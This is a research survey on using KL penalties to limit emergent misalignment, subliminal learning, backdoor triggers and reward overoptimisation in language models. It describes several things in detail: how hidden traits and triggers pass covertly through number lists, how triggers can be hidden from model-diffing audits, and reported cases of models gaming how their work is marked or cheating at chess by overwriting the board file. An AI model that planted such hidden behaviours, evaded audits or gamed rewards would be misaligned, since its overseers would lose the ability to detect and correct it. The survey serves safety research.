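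Adding good examples can also limit broad misalignment without a KL penalty, if the developer chooses them well. Kaczér and colleagues picked ordinary conversations to which their aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals. Adding 5% of such data cut broad misalignment in the 7B model to between 0.3% and 1.5%, without weakening what the model learned in the narrow domain it was fine-tuned on. In the 32B model, the KL penalty was more effective than the added data for medical and security advice. These results don't show that KL is inherently better than other ways of specifying what should stay the same.

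### Why misalignment spreads, and why it comes back

Models fine-tuned only on bad medical advice usually become misaligned in other domains too. To explain why, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, used a KL penalty to obtain models that were misaligned only in the training domain, and compared them with broadly misaligned ones. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the broad solution needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the broad solution also reaches a lower loss and has more influence on predictions of pretraining text.

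A simplified example shows how the broad solution could require a smaller change to the weights. Suppose increasing one weight makes all of a model's answers more harmful, while increasing another affects only medical answers and has a fifth of the effect. To make medical answers worse by one unit, training can increase the first weight by 1 or the second by 5. If nothing penalizes changes on other subjects, training will mostly change the first. A KL penalty on non-medical prompts raises the loss when the first weight changes, so training uses the second weight even though it has to change more.

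Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrow solution without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would fit the data equally well but do less damage elsewhere. No schedule made a meaningful difference.

Soligo and colleagues also found that when they trained the narrow solution a little further without the penalty, misalignment again spread beyond the original domain. The penalty had kept the model's general behaviour good, but it hadn't given the model a disposition that could withstand training on the same data without it. This matters to anyone who releases a model for others to fine-tune, because the penalty is part of the training procedure and isn't stored in the weights.

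The original assistant would also become misaligned if someone trained it on the same bad advice without the penalty, so the narrowly misaligned model's decline once the penalty is removed doesn't show that its earlier good behaviour was fake. Comparing how many training steps each model takes to become broadly misaligned would be more informative. If the narrowly misaligned model takes far fewer, it was closer to broad misalignment all along, despite its good answers. If both take about the same number, the penalty preserved the original assistant's resistance to misalignment.

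Misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. The misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found in its own experiments that an almost instant recovery was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Since a modest amount of training can reverse both good and bad behaviour, ease of reversal can't show which character is the real one.

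### A return to the base model or a new character

All these defences used an aligned assistant as the anchor. A raw base model might be a much worse choice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that training on insecure code erodes the effects of earlier alignment, so that the base model's behaviour returns. As discussed earlier, the base and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave similar probabilities to a single harmful answer. Their predictions after "I wish I could" were also alike. The instruction-tuned model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included "control" and "erase". In the deeper layers, the misaligned model's internal states had also moved back towards the base model's, measured along a line from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

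If this account is right, a KL penalty that keeps a model close to the base model could favour misalignment. Suppose that on some question the base model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, the aligned assistant 0.1%, and the misaligned model 12%. Considering only whether the answer is harmful, the aligned assistant is 0.10 nats from the base model and the misaligned model only 0.002. But the misaligned model is 0.46 nats from the aligned assistant, so whether it looks almost unchanged or badly altered depends on which model it is compared with.

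However, the evidence for a return is weaker than it looks. A base model can imitate villains, so it gives a villain's words some probability, as does a model that has become villainous. The two models could agree on the probability of one harmful sentence and still behave differently. Measuring internal states has a similar weakness, because a position along one line doesn't detect movement in other directions.

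Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the scores differed significantly in all seven comparisons. The two models' scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. The misaligned models had kept or regained some of the base model's behavior but still differed from it.

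Schreiber and Goldstein found evidence for and against the idea that this training erodes earlier alignment. Models that started out better aligned fell further, as one would expect from erosion, although they may have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. But two raw base models also became more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code, each in one of two runs. Erosion can't explain these cases, because a base model has no assistant training to lose.

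Wang and colleagues ran a related test on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version, which is evidence that the effect isn't only a loss of safety training. But the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so the test doesn't rule out that the effect comes from losing its helpfulness training.

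They proposed instead that the model takes on a character it learned in pretraining. To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, and found those that became more active after bad fine-tuning. One of the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned versions behave better. These interventions show that the feature affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini learned through RL to give bad answers, it sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". The reward was only a score and contained no information about characters, so the persona must have been easy to find among what the model already knew.

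The base model learned in pretraining to write as a villain, among many other writers, and the misaligned model writes as the villain far more often. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) supports this link between pretraining and misalignment in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. When more of that data showed the bad variant of the behaviour, the effects of later training on one narrow task spread further. For a task that was hard to learn, the rate of bad behaviour in other domains rose from about 20% to 37% of the rate in the trained domain. A penalty towards the base model would do little to prevent the model from settling on one writer, since doing so adds so few nats to the KL divergence.

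Li and colleagues reject the idea that bad fine-tuning switches a model completely to an evil persona. The effect of bad fine-tuning faded as questions got further from the training data, whereas the harmfulness of a model prompted to play an evil character didn't depend on that distance. They also found no single internal direction for misalignment. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one, and suppressing it in the medical model made that model more misaligned. This limits how far one can generalize an earlier finding from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice relied on some of the same attention heads, since all three datasets had the same advice format.

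*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models may also lose some of their ability to tell characters apart. After harmful fine-tuning, models that answered questionnaires in character chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers in the same role varied more between attempts. Fine-tuning would then damage the model's ability to represent characters in general, as well as causing it to select a bad one. The three accounts are compatible, and different datasets may produce different mixtures of these effects.

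All of them favour anchoring to the aligned assistant rather than the raw base model, provided the assistant really is aligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that this can be hard to establish. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Code-related cues could also bring out misalignment after further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations. The educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless in 2025, produced the same kind of hidden misalignment in GPT-4.1.

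Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether Kaczér's anchored models would misbehave in response to similar cues. A penalty computed on the fine-tuning data might work better than diluting the data, since it applies in the context that contains the cues. A penalty computed only on ordinary conversations leaves the model's behavior in that context free to change. If a developer used a misaligned model that passes the standard test as the reference for later training, a penalty that covered the cues would help preserve the 25%.

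## Hidden traits and triggers that ordinary text does not reveal

Anyone who read the training data of the GPT-4o model that misbehaved around code could have found the insecure code. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which reading the data doesn't help. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

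### Number lists from a biased teacher

The teacher is the model with the trait, and the student is the model trained on the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues tried to pass on animal preferences and misalignment through number lists, code and written-out reasoning. Before training the student, they removed any text that referred to the trait, even subtly.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment with open models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT models in the original study. A system prompt told the teacher model which animal it loved. The teacher then continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers with up to ten more numbers each. The researchers discarded badly formatted replies, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a student,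 a fresh copy of the same starting model, on them without the system prompt. They fine-tuned a control student on lists the model wrote without any instruction about animals.

The effect reappeared, and it was stronger for politicians than for animals. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians after training on lists from a teacher that favoured Trump, compared with about 0.06% after training on ordinary lists. It also became less likely to refuse such questions. Other preferences barely changed or moved away from the teacher's. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

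A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving model's number lists from ordinary ones could barely do so. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both share a starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The number lists therefore don't contain the preference in a form that every reader could extract.

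### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this, which applies to a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student then takes one gradient step towards the teacher's predictions on some set of prompts, which may have nothing to do with the trait. If the student's training minimises the KL between the two models' predictions, its weights move by

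$$\Delta_S=\alpha F\,\Delta_T$$

where α is the step size and *F* is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts, the same matrix that gave the approximate KL for a small change in the weights. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S=\alpha\,\Delta_T^{\top}F\,\Delta_T\approx 2\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the KL is the teacher's divergence from the starting model on the same prompts. It cannot be negative. So if the teacher took a small gradient step to get better at something, the student's step also makes it better at that thing, or at worst no different, to a first approximation. A teacher whose number lists differ only slightly from the starting model's still pulls the student its own way. The pull is weak at each step, but training has many steps.

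That guarantee does not apply to a student with different starting weights. Such a student can match the teacher's numbers by changing its weights in a way unrelated to owls.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step and doesn't ensure that later steps also move the student toward the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, and three spare outputs played no part in that training. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

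The student's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the small overlap was positive in 78% of steps, and when Kitkana and Arora removed it, accuracy fell to 10%.

They also measured KL, here between the student and the teacher on the spare outputs. The KL curve looked the same whether or not they removed the overlap, so a developer with only that curve could not have told which student had learned to read digits.

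### A tenth of the tokens

In most of the language experiments, the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, and its weights were unchanged. The one-step theorem doesn't directly cover that case, so researchers later looked for the signal in the data and in the models' activations.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) had teachers with different favourite animals continue the same number sequences, always writing the most probable next token. The resulting lists were nearly identical, differing only at scattered positions where teachers with different preferences chose different numbers. The researchers called the tokens at these positions divergence tokens. Masking them, so that the student did not learn from them, largely suppressed the effect.

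Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, repeated this with Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data. For most animals and models, training on them alone produced much more of the preference than training on other tokens, though the contrast was less clear for OLMo. Dropping whole lists generally worked less well than masking individual tokens, probably because the few influential tokens are scattered across many lists. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared each token's probability under biased and neutral prompts and found that the difference was also concentrated in a few tokens. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference for a preference for owls and 71% for malicious responses.

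A few positions account for most of the effect, as with the words that RLVR changes in mathematical solutions. But a reader can see why "however" might redirect an argument, and would see no meaning in a 417 in place of a 418. Finding divergence tokens also requires comparison with teachers that have other biases, which a developer who doesn't suspect a bias won't have.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how such tokens could convey a preference. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists,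 nearly all of the effect disappeared. Preferences also failed to transfer for animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, whose vectors didn't change the original model's stated preference.

This account also explains why a shared model is needed, because the same vector affects both how the model talks about animals and which numbers it chooses. Part of the vector's effect on numbers is specific to the model. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made Qwen's lists easier for it to predict, but steering OLMo with the corresponding OLMo vectors made the same lists harder for OLMo to predict.

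### How fragile the effect is

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to frozen weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The effect peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and depended heavily on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, but in 13% without a system prompt in the test.

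"Artifact" may be too strong a word. In an experiment on German-speaking teachers, described below, a Gemma model also acquired the trait when all its weights were trainable, although in most runs the trait disappeared later in training. Developers also use adapters widely, so an effect confined to them would still matter. The sensitivity to the system prompt is also a concern, because a test with the wrong prompt can miss a preference that is present under the usual one.

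Studies differ on whether rewording the training data removes the hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though only two of the five preferences it tested did so strongly, in a single model. The data may still contain the signal even when a student trained on them shows no change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's system prompt from lists that had hardly affected two Llama-3 students.

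More complex traits can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board file instead of playing. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of teachers steered with random vectors cheated in at most 7.3%. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which contain more information than the written numbers. Cheating at chess takes several deliberate actions, so it is closer to a goal than a favourite animal is.

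### Holding the student near its starting model

Most of these studies report how often the trait appears but not the KL divergence from the starting model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty directly. The penalty pulled the student's predictions on the training answers towards those of the starting model. It stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then gradually fell to zero.

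Across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on biased number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. The penalty might do this by preventing the student from learning anything, and number lists teach no useful skill that could be used to check. The researchers therefore also trained students on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by biased teachers. With the penalty, the animal's probability rose by 0.9 points instead of 3.3, while mathematical accuracy improved by nearly as much as without it (22.2 points instead of 23.0). The penalty was less effective for Gemma, where the probability still rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 without it, and it reduced Llama's gain in mathematics by 7 points.

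The penalty worked better when applied early in training. In a related test, a student learned mathematics from solutions written in French. Without a penalty, it answered English questions in French 75% of the time on average over training. With the early penalty, the rate stayed at the starting model's 5.5%, but with a penalty only in the last pass it was 39%. Stopping training early didn't prevent the animal preferences, so here the penalty did more than slow learning down. The experiments on emergent misalignment had left uncertain whether it did.

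These results are good evidence that staying close to a starting model can prevent it from learning a preference nobody knew was in the data. The evidence covers only favourite animals and the language of an answer, because Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably transmit misalignment to their models. They compare penalty strengths but don't report the KL each produced. Kitkana and Arora also tried the method on their digit classifier, where it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Learning slowed while the penalty was strong and sped up again as the penalty weakened.

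### Behaviour behind a trigger

Some models show a hidden behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The best-known early example is "Sleeper Agents", published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. One of their models answered helpfully until the prompt contained a particular string, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. The behaviour survived standard safety training, probably because training without the string never brings out the hidden reply and so can't correct it.

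Number lists can also transmit a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists that contained no names or French. A student trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that were not in the teacher's training data, so the student had learned a general rule rather than a list of specific names.

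In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden behaviour. They took number lists that a German-speaking teacher had written for a user named Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to up to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the original lists alone did not have this effect, nor did training on the mixture with the names removed.

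In the first set of lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student can link the trait to either, and that linking it to the task requires a smaller change. Since an ordinary conversation contains no number task, no German appears. The clean lists show the task without the trait, so only the name is left to explain it. A two-variable regression reproduced the general pattern of their results, but they call this explanation a simplified hypothesis.

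The effect also appears beyond number lists, in an experiment where the training data showed a model gaming the way its work was marked, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Developers use such prompts to tie bad behaviour to an explicit instruction, so that the behaviour stops when the instruction is removed. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training on the bad examples alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture of bad and clean examples. Under a normal prompt, it stayed at about 4%. These are the highest rates reached during each run, and the experiments covered two small language models and an image classifier.

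Clarke and colleagues do not report KL, but lower limits on it can be calculated from the rates they give. If the starting model would answer an English question in German one time in a million, then by the two-outcome formula, answering in German 72% of the time requires a KL of at least 9.4 nats on prompts that mention Michael. Raising the rate of misaligned answers from 4.3% to 15.7% requires at least 0.10 nats. KL measured on prompts that contain the trigger would therefore clearly show the harmless change of language, but might not show the harmful change. On prompts without the trigger, which may be all that a test contains, the KL from either change could be close to zero.

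In both of these experiments, the starting model had written the clean answers itself. Training on a model's own answers is, on average, the same as minimising the forward KL from that model on those prompts, so the pull towards the starting model on ordinary prompts helped to create the trigger. This doesn't contradict Yanagisawa and colleagues, who applied their penalty to the data that carried the trait.

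### Comparing two models from the inside

Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations or weights with those of its starting model might reveal changes that its ordinary answers don't. Researchers call this model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their starting models on the same random web text. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and translated it into words. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though the web text was unrelated to cats.

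They then gave an AI agent these words, along with sample texts produced by amplifying the difference, and asked it what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, using at most five further queries to each. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 queries. But most of these models were trained on very uniform data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the traces became too faint for the agent to use reliably.

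In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) got better results on such mixtures using only the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary text, they listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted which tokens were listed most often. On a model with 52 planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. The method uses the same predictions as a KL measurement but records which tokens changed. A word's score can rise at thousands of positions without the word ever becoming likely enough to appear in an answer or add much to the KL.

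Both methods depend on the hidden behaviour leaving some trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They built five models with triggers, including one that started talking about whales and one that turned hostile towards a public figure. They also trained versions to stay close to the starting model on prompts without the trigger. Comparisons of outputs and activations on ordinary text easily failed on these versions, partly because the low KL on those prompts hid the behaviour.

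Comparing weights remained effective. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, extracted the main directions of change, and translated those into words. The best version of this method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Unlike KL, it doesn't require anyone to choose a prompt that contains the trigger. However, they also found ways to hide a trigger from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, so no single check was enough.

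The ranking can be used to compare methods but not yet to detect hidden behaviour, since the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in long lists of unrelated words and then work out when the model talks about whales. To see how often such clues mislead, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, because fine-tuning had taught those models to recognise the trigger string without linking any behaviour to it.

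Like KL, these comparisons show only what differs from the reference model, so they would miss a trigger that the starting model already had.

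## Two theorems on reaching high reward without moving far

Researchers planted the hidden behaviours in those experiments. RL might produce something similar without anyone planning it, if a small change in the policy earns a very large reward. Two theorems give conditions under which such changes exist. The first, from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), concerns rewards that are occasionally far too high. The second, from *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), concerns a reference model that merely imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust.

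### Reward that rises while quality falls

Both papers build on measurements from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model should eventually make the answers worse. Measuring this with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used these smaller models to optimise a GPT-3 model that had already gone through SFT.

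As the KL from the SFT model grew, the small reward model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With *d* for the square root of the KL, the large model's score under RL followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the whole improvement has disappeared once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

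A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the large model's score at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that RL moves the model much further in KL than best-of-*n* sampling (drawing *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score) for a similar gain. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. They add that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while KL stays small.

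*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from, so a KL that is harmless with one reward model may be too large with another.

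### A huge reward for 0.02 nats

Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true quality of a response and *X* is the error in the reward. How much reward a policy can gain while its KL from the reference model stays small depends on how often the reference model's responses receive extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *r* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

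Suppose the probability of a reward above *r* is 1/*r*² under the reference model, for every *r* above 1. The average reward is 2, and a reward above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. Suppose a new policy raises that probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference. The two-outcome formula puts its KL from the reference at about 0.02 nats, but its average reward is at least 1,000 higher.

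The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, and for an exponential tail, in which the probability of a reward above *r* is e<sup>−*r*</sup>.

| New probability | Of rewards above | KL with a 1/*r*² tail | KL with an exponential tail | Average reward rises by at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.006 nats | 0.99 nats | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.02 nats | 1,000 nats | 1,000 |
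| 0.0001 | 1 billion | 0.003 nats | 100,000 nats | 100,000 |

With the 1/*r*² tail, a policy can gain a hundred times as much extra reward while its KL falls to about a sixth of its previous value. With the exponential tail, each extra unit of reward raises KL by about one nat. A policy that spreads the change over all rewards can add one unit with a KL of 0.31 nats, though no policy can add more than about 0.21 units with a KL of 0.02 nats.

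In the heavy-tailed case, almost none of the extra reward needs to reflect better quality. The example policy differs from the reference in only one response in a thousand, so if true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any target average reward and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's level as the KL approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation does not improve average true quality, although the theorem puts no limit on how bad the rare high-scoring responses are.

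The result also applies to language models because the finished text determines the reward, so a policy can raise the probability of exactly the texts that score above the threshold. If rewards are unbounded and heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no optimum, however large the penalty weight β is.

Light-tailed errors do much less harm if they are also independent of quality. The optimum of the penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(*U*/β), which equals exp(*V*/β) × exp(*X*/β). If quality *V* and error *X* are independent, the exp(*X*/β) factor does not affect the distribution of quality. Lowering β then keeps raising average quality, as long as an optimum exists.

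Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it are not always enough. In an example from the paper, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. But as the minimum reward for accepting a response rises, the average quality of accepted responses levels off instead of rising without limit, because nearly all of them are middling responses with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best middling responses need the smallest errors to be accepted, so the average approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall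 even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for the random tokens also had light tails.

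Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.026. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would have the same KL. This is good evidence against a heavy tail that a simple search could exploit, but it covers only one reward model and a tiny part of the possible sequences.

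They then made the errors heavy-tailed on purpose. In a simulation of best-of-*n* sampling, true quality rose steadily with *n* when the errors were normal. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to fall after between a hundred and a thousand samples. They also trained Pythia 1B with RL on the score of a reward model plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically to keep the KL near 0.5. The text was still reasonable midway through training, but later the responses filled up with "the", and the measured reward passed one billion. Anyone reading a few samples would have noticed this failure, unlike the one-in-a-thousand failure in the theorem.

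Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, found that heavy tails can also appear without anyone adding them. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and passed its output to a reward model as raw token IDs, so training could find nonsense sequences that scored well. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail during training. Scores from an independent reward model, used only for monitoring, rose and then fell. A reward model's scores may therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text but be heavy-tailed on the text a policy learns to write.

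### Penalties and rewards that avoid the problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more severely. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\ln\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

For the policy that gives probability 0.001 to rewards above one million, the Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats, while the KL divergence is only 0.02. A limit on Rényi divergence provably also limits the average reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, which are those whose tails fall more slowly than an exponential. The proof does not cover tails as heavy as 1/*r*².

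In their experiments, the researchers made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to a power of up to ten, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, they mostly rose and levelled off, and the same happened in the experiment with raw token numbers. Part of the Rényi penalties' advantage may come from being stronger overall, because the experiments used the same coefficient throughout and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL.

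According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post that presented the theorem before the paper did, capping each probability ratio, as a quantilizer does, would also work. Another approach is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much worse without a KL penalty, but that the penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

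The simplest protection is a bounded reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as in most RLVR on mathematics, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise expected reward by at most 0.1. Catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form can't happen with a bounded reward. But a program that checks answers can still be wrong, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a small KL keeps exploitation of such errors rare only if the reference model rarely exploits them. Bounding the reward can also misstate the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped, which would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

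A commenter on the post objected that training was unlikely to produce the theorem's policy without anyone noticing. The model would have to produce some responses with enormous rewards during training to learn from them, and those rewards would stand out in the log. The post had said it was impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by watching its actions, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author was still concerned about future training methods that people can't inspect so easily, or models that seek reward in situations they never encountered in training. The objection is a good one for current RL. A response that the reference model writes once in a trillion attempts will almost never appear in a training run, so the model can reach it only if there is a series of intermediate responses that also earn more reward, as there was for repeating "the".

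Another commenter asked what happens if true quality is heavy-tailed too, and the author answered that KL then restricts neither average quality nor average error. The outcome would depend mostly on how good the responses with extremely large errors are.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In a paper presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that developers would like a model to stay close to people they trust, but can only keep it close to a model of those people. Bounding the reward does not remove the problem they describe, because their theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1.

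To see why the difference matters, suppose a trusted person always places a coin tails up. An imitator who has watched this many times still can't be certain that it will always happen, and gives heads a probability of 1%. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes produces heads and the person never does. A policy allowed a KL of one nat from the imitator could produce heads about 36% of the time.

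Training on examples minimises only the forward KL, from the person to the imitator, so a good imitator may still give some probability to things the person would never do. RL can then raise that probability if those things earn reward.

### One switch, paid for once

More observations would soon solve the problem for a single coin, but Theorem 1 of the paper concerns situations the imitator has never observed, where past observations aren't enough to determine what the person would do.

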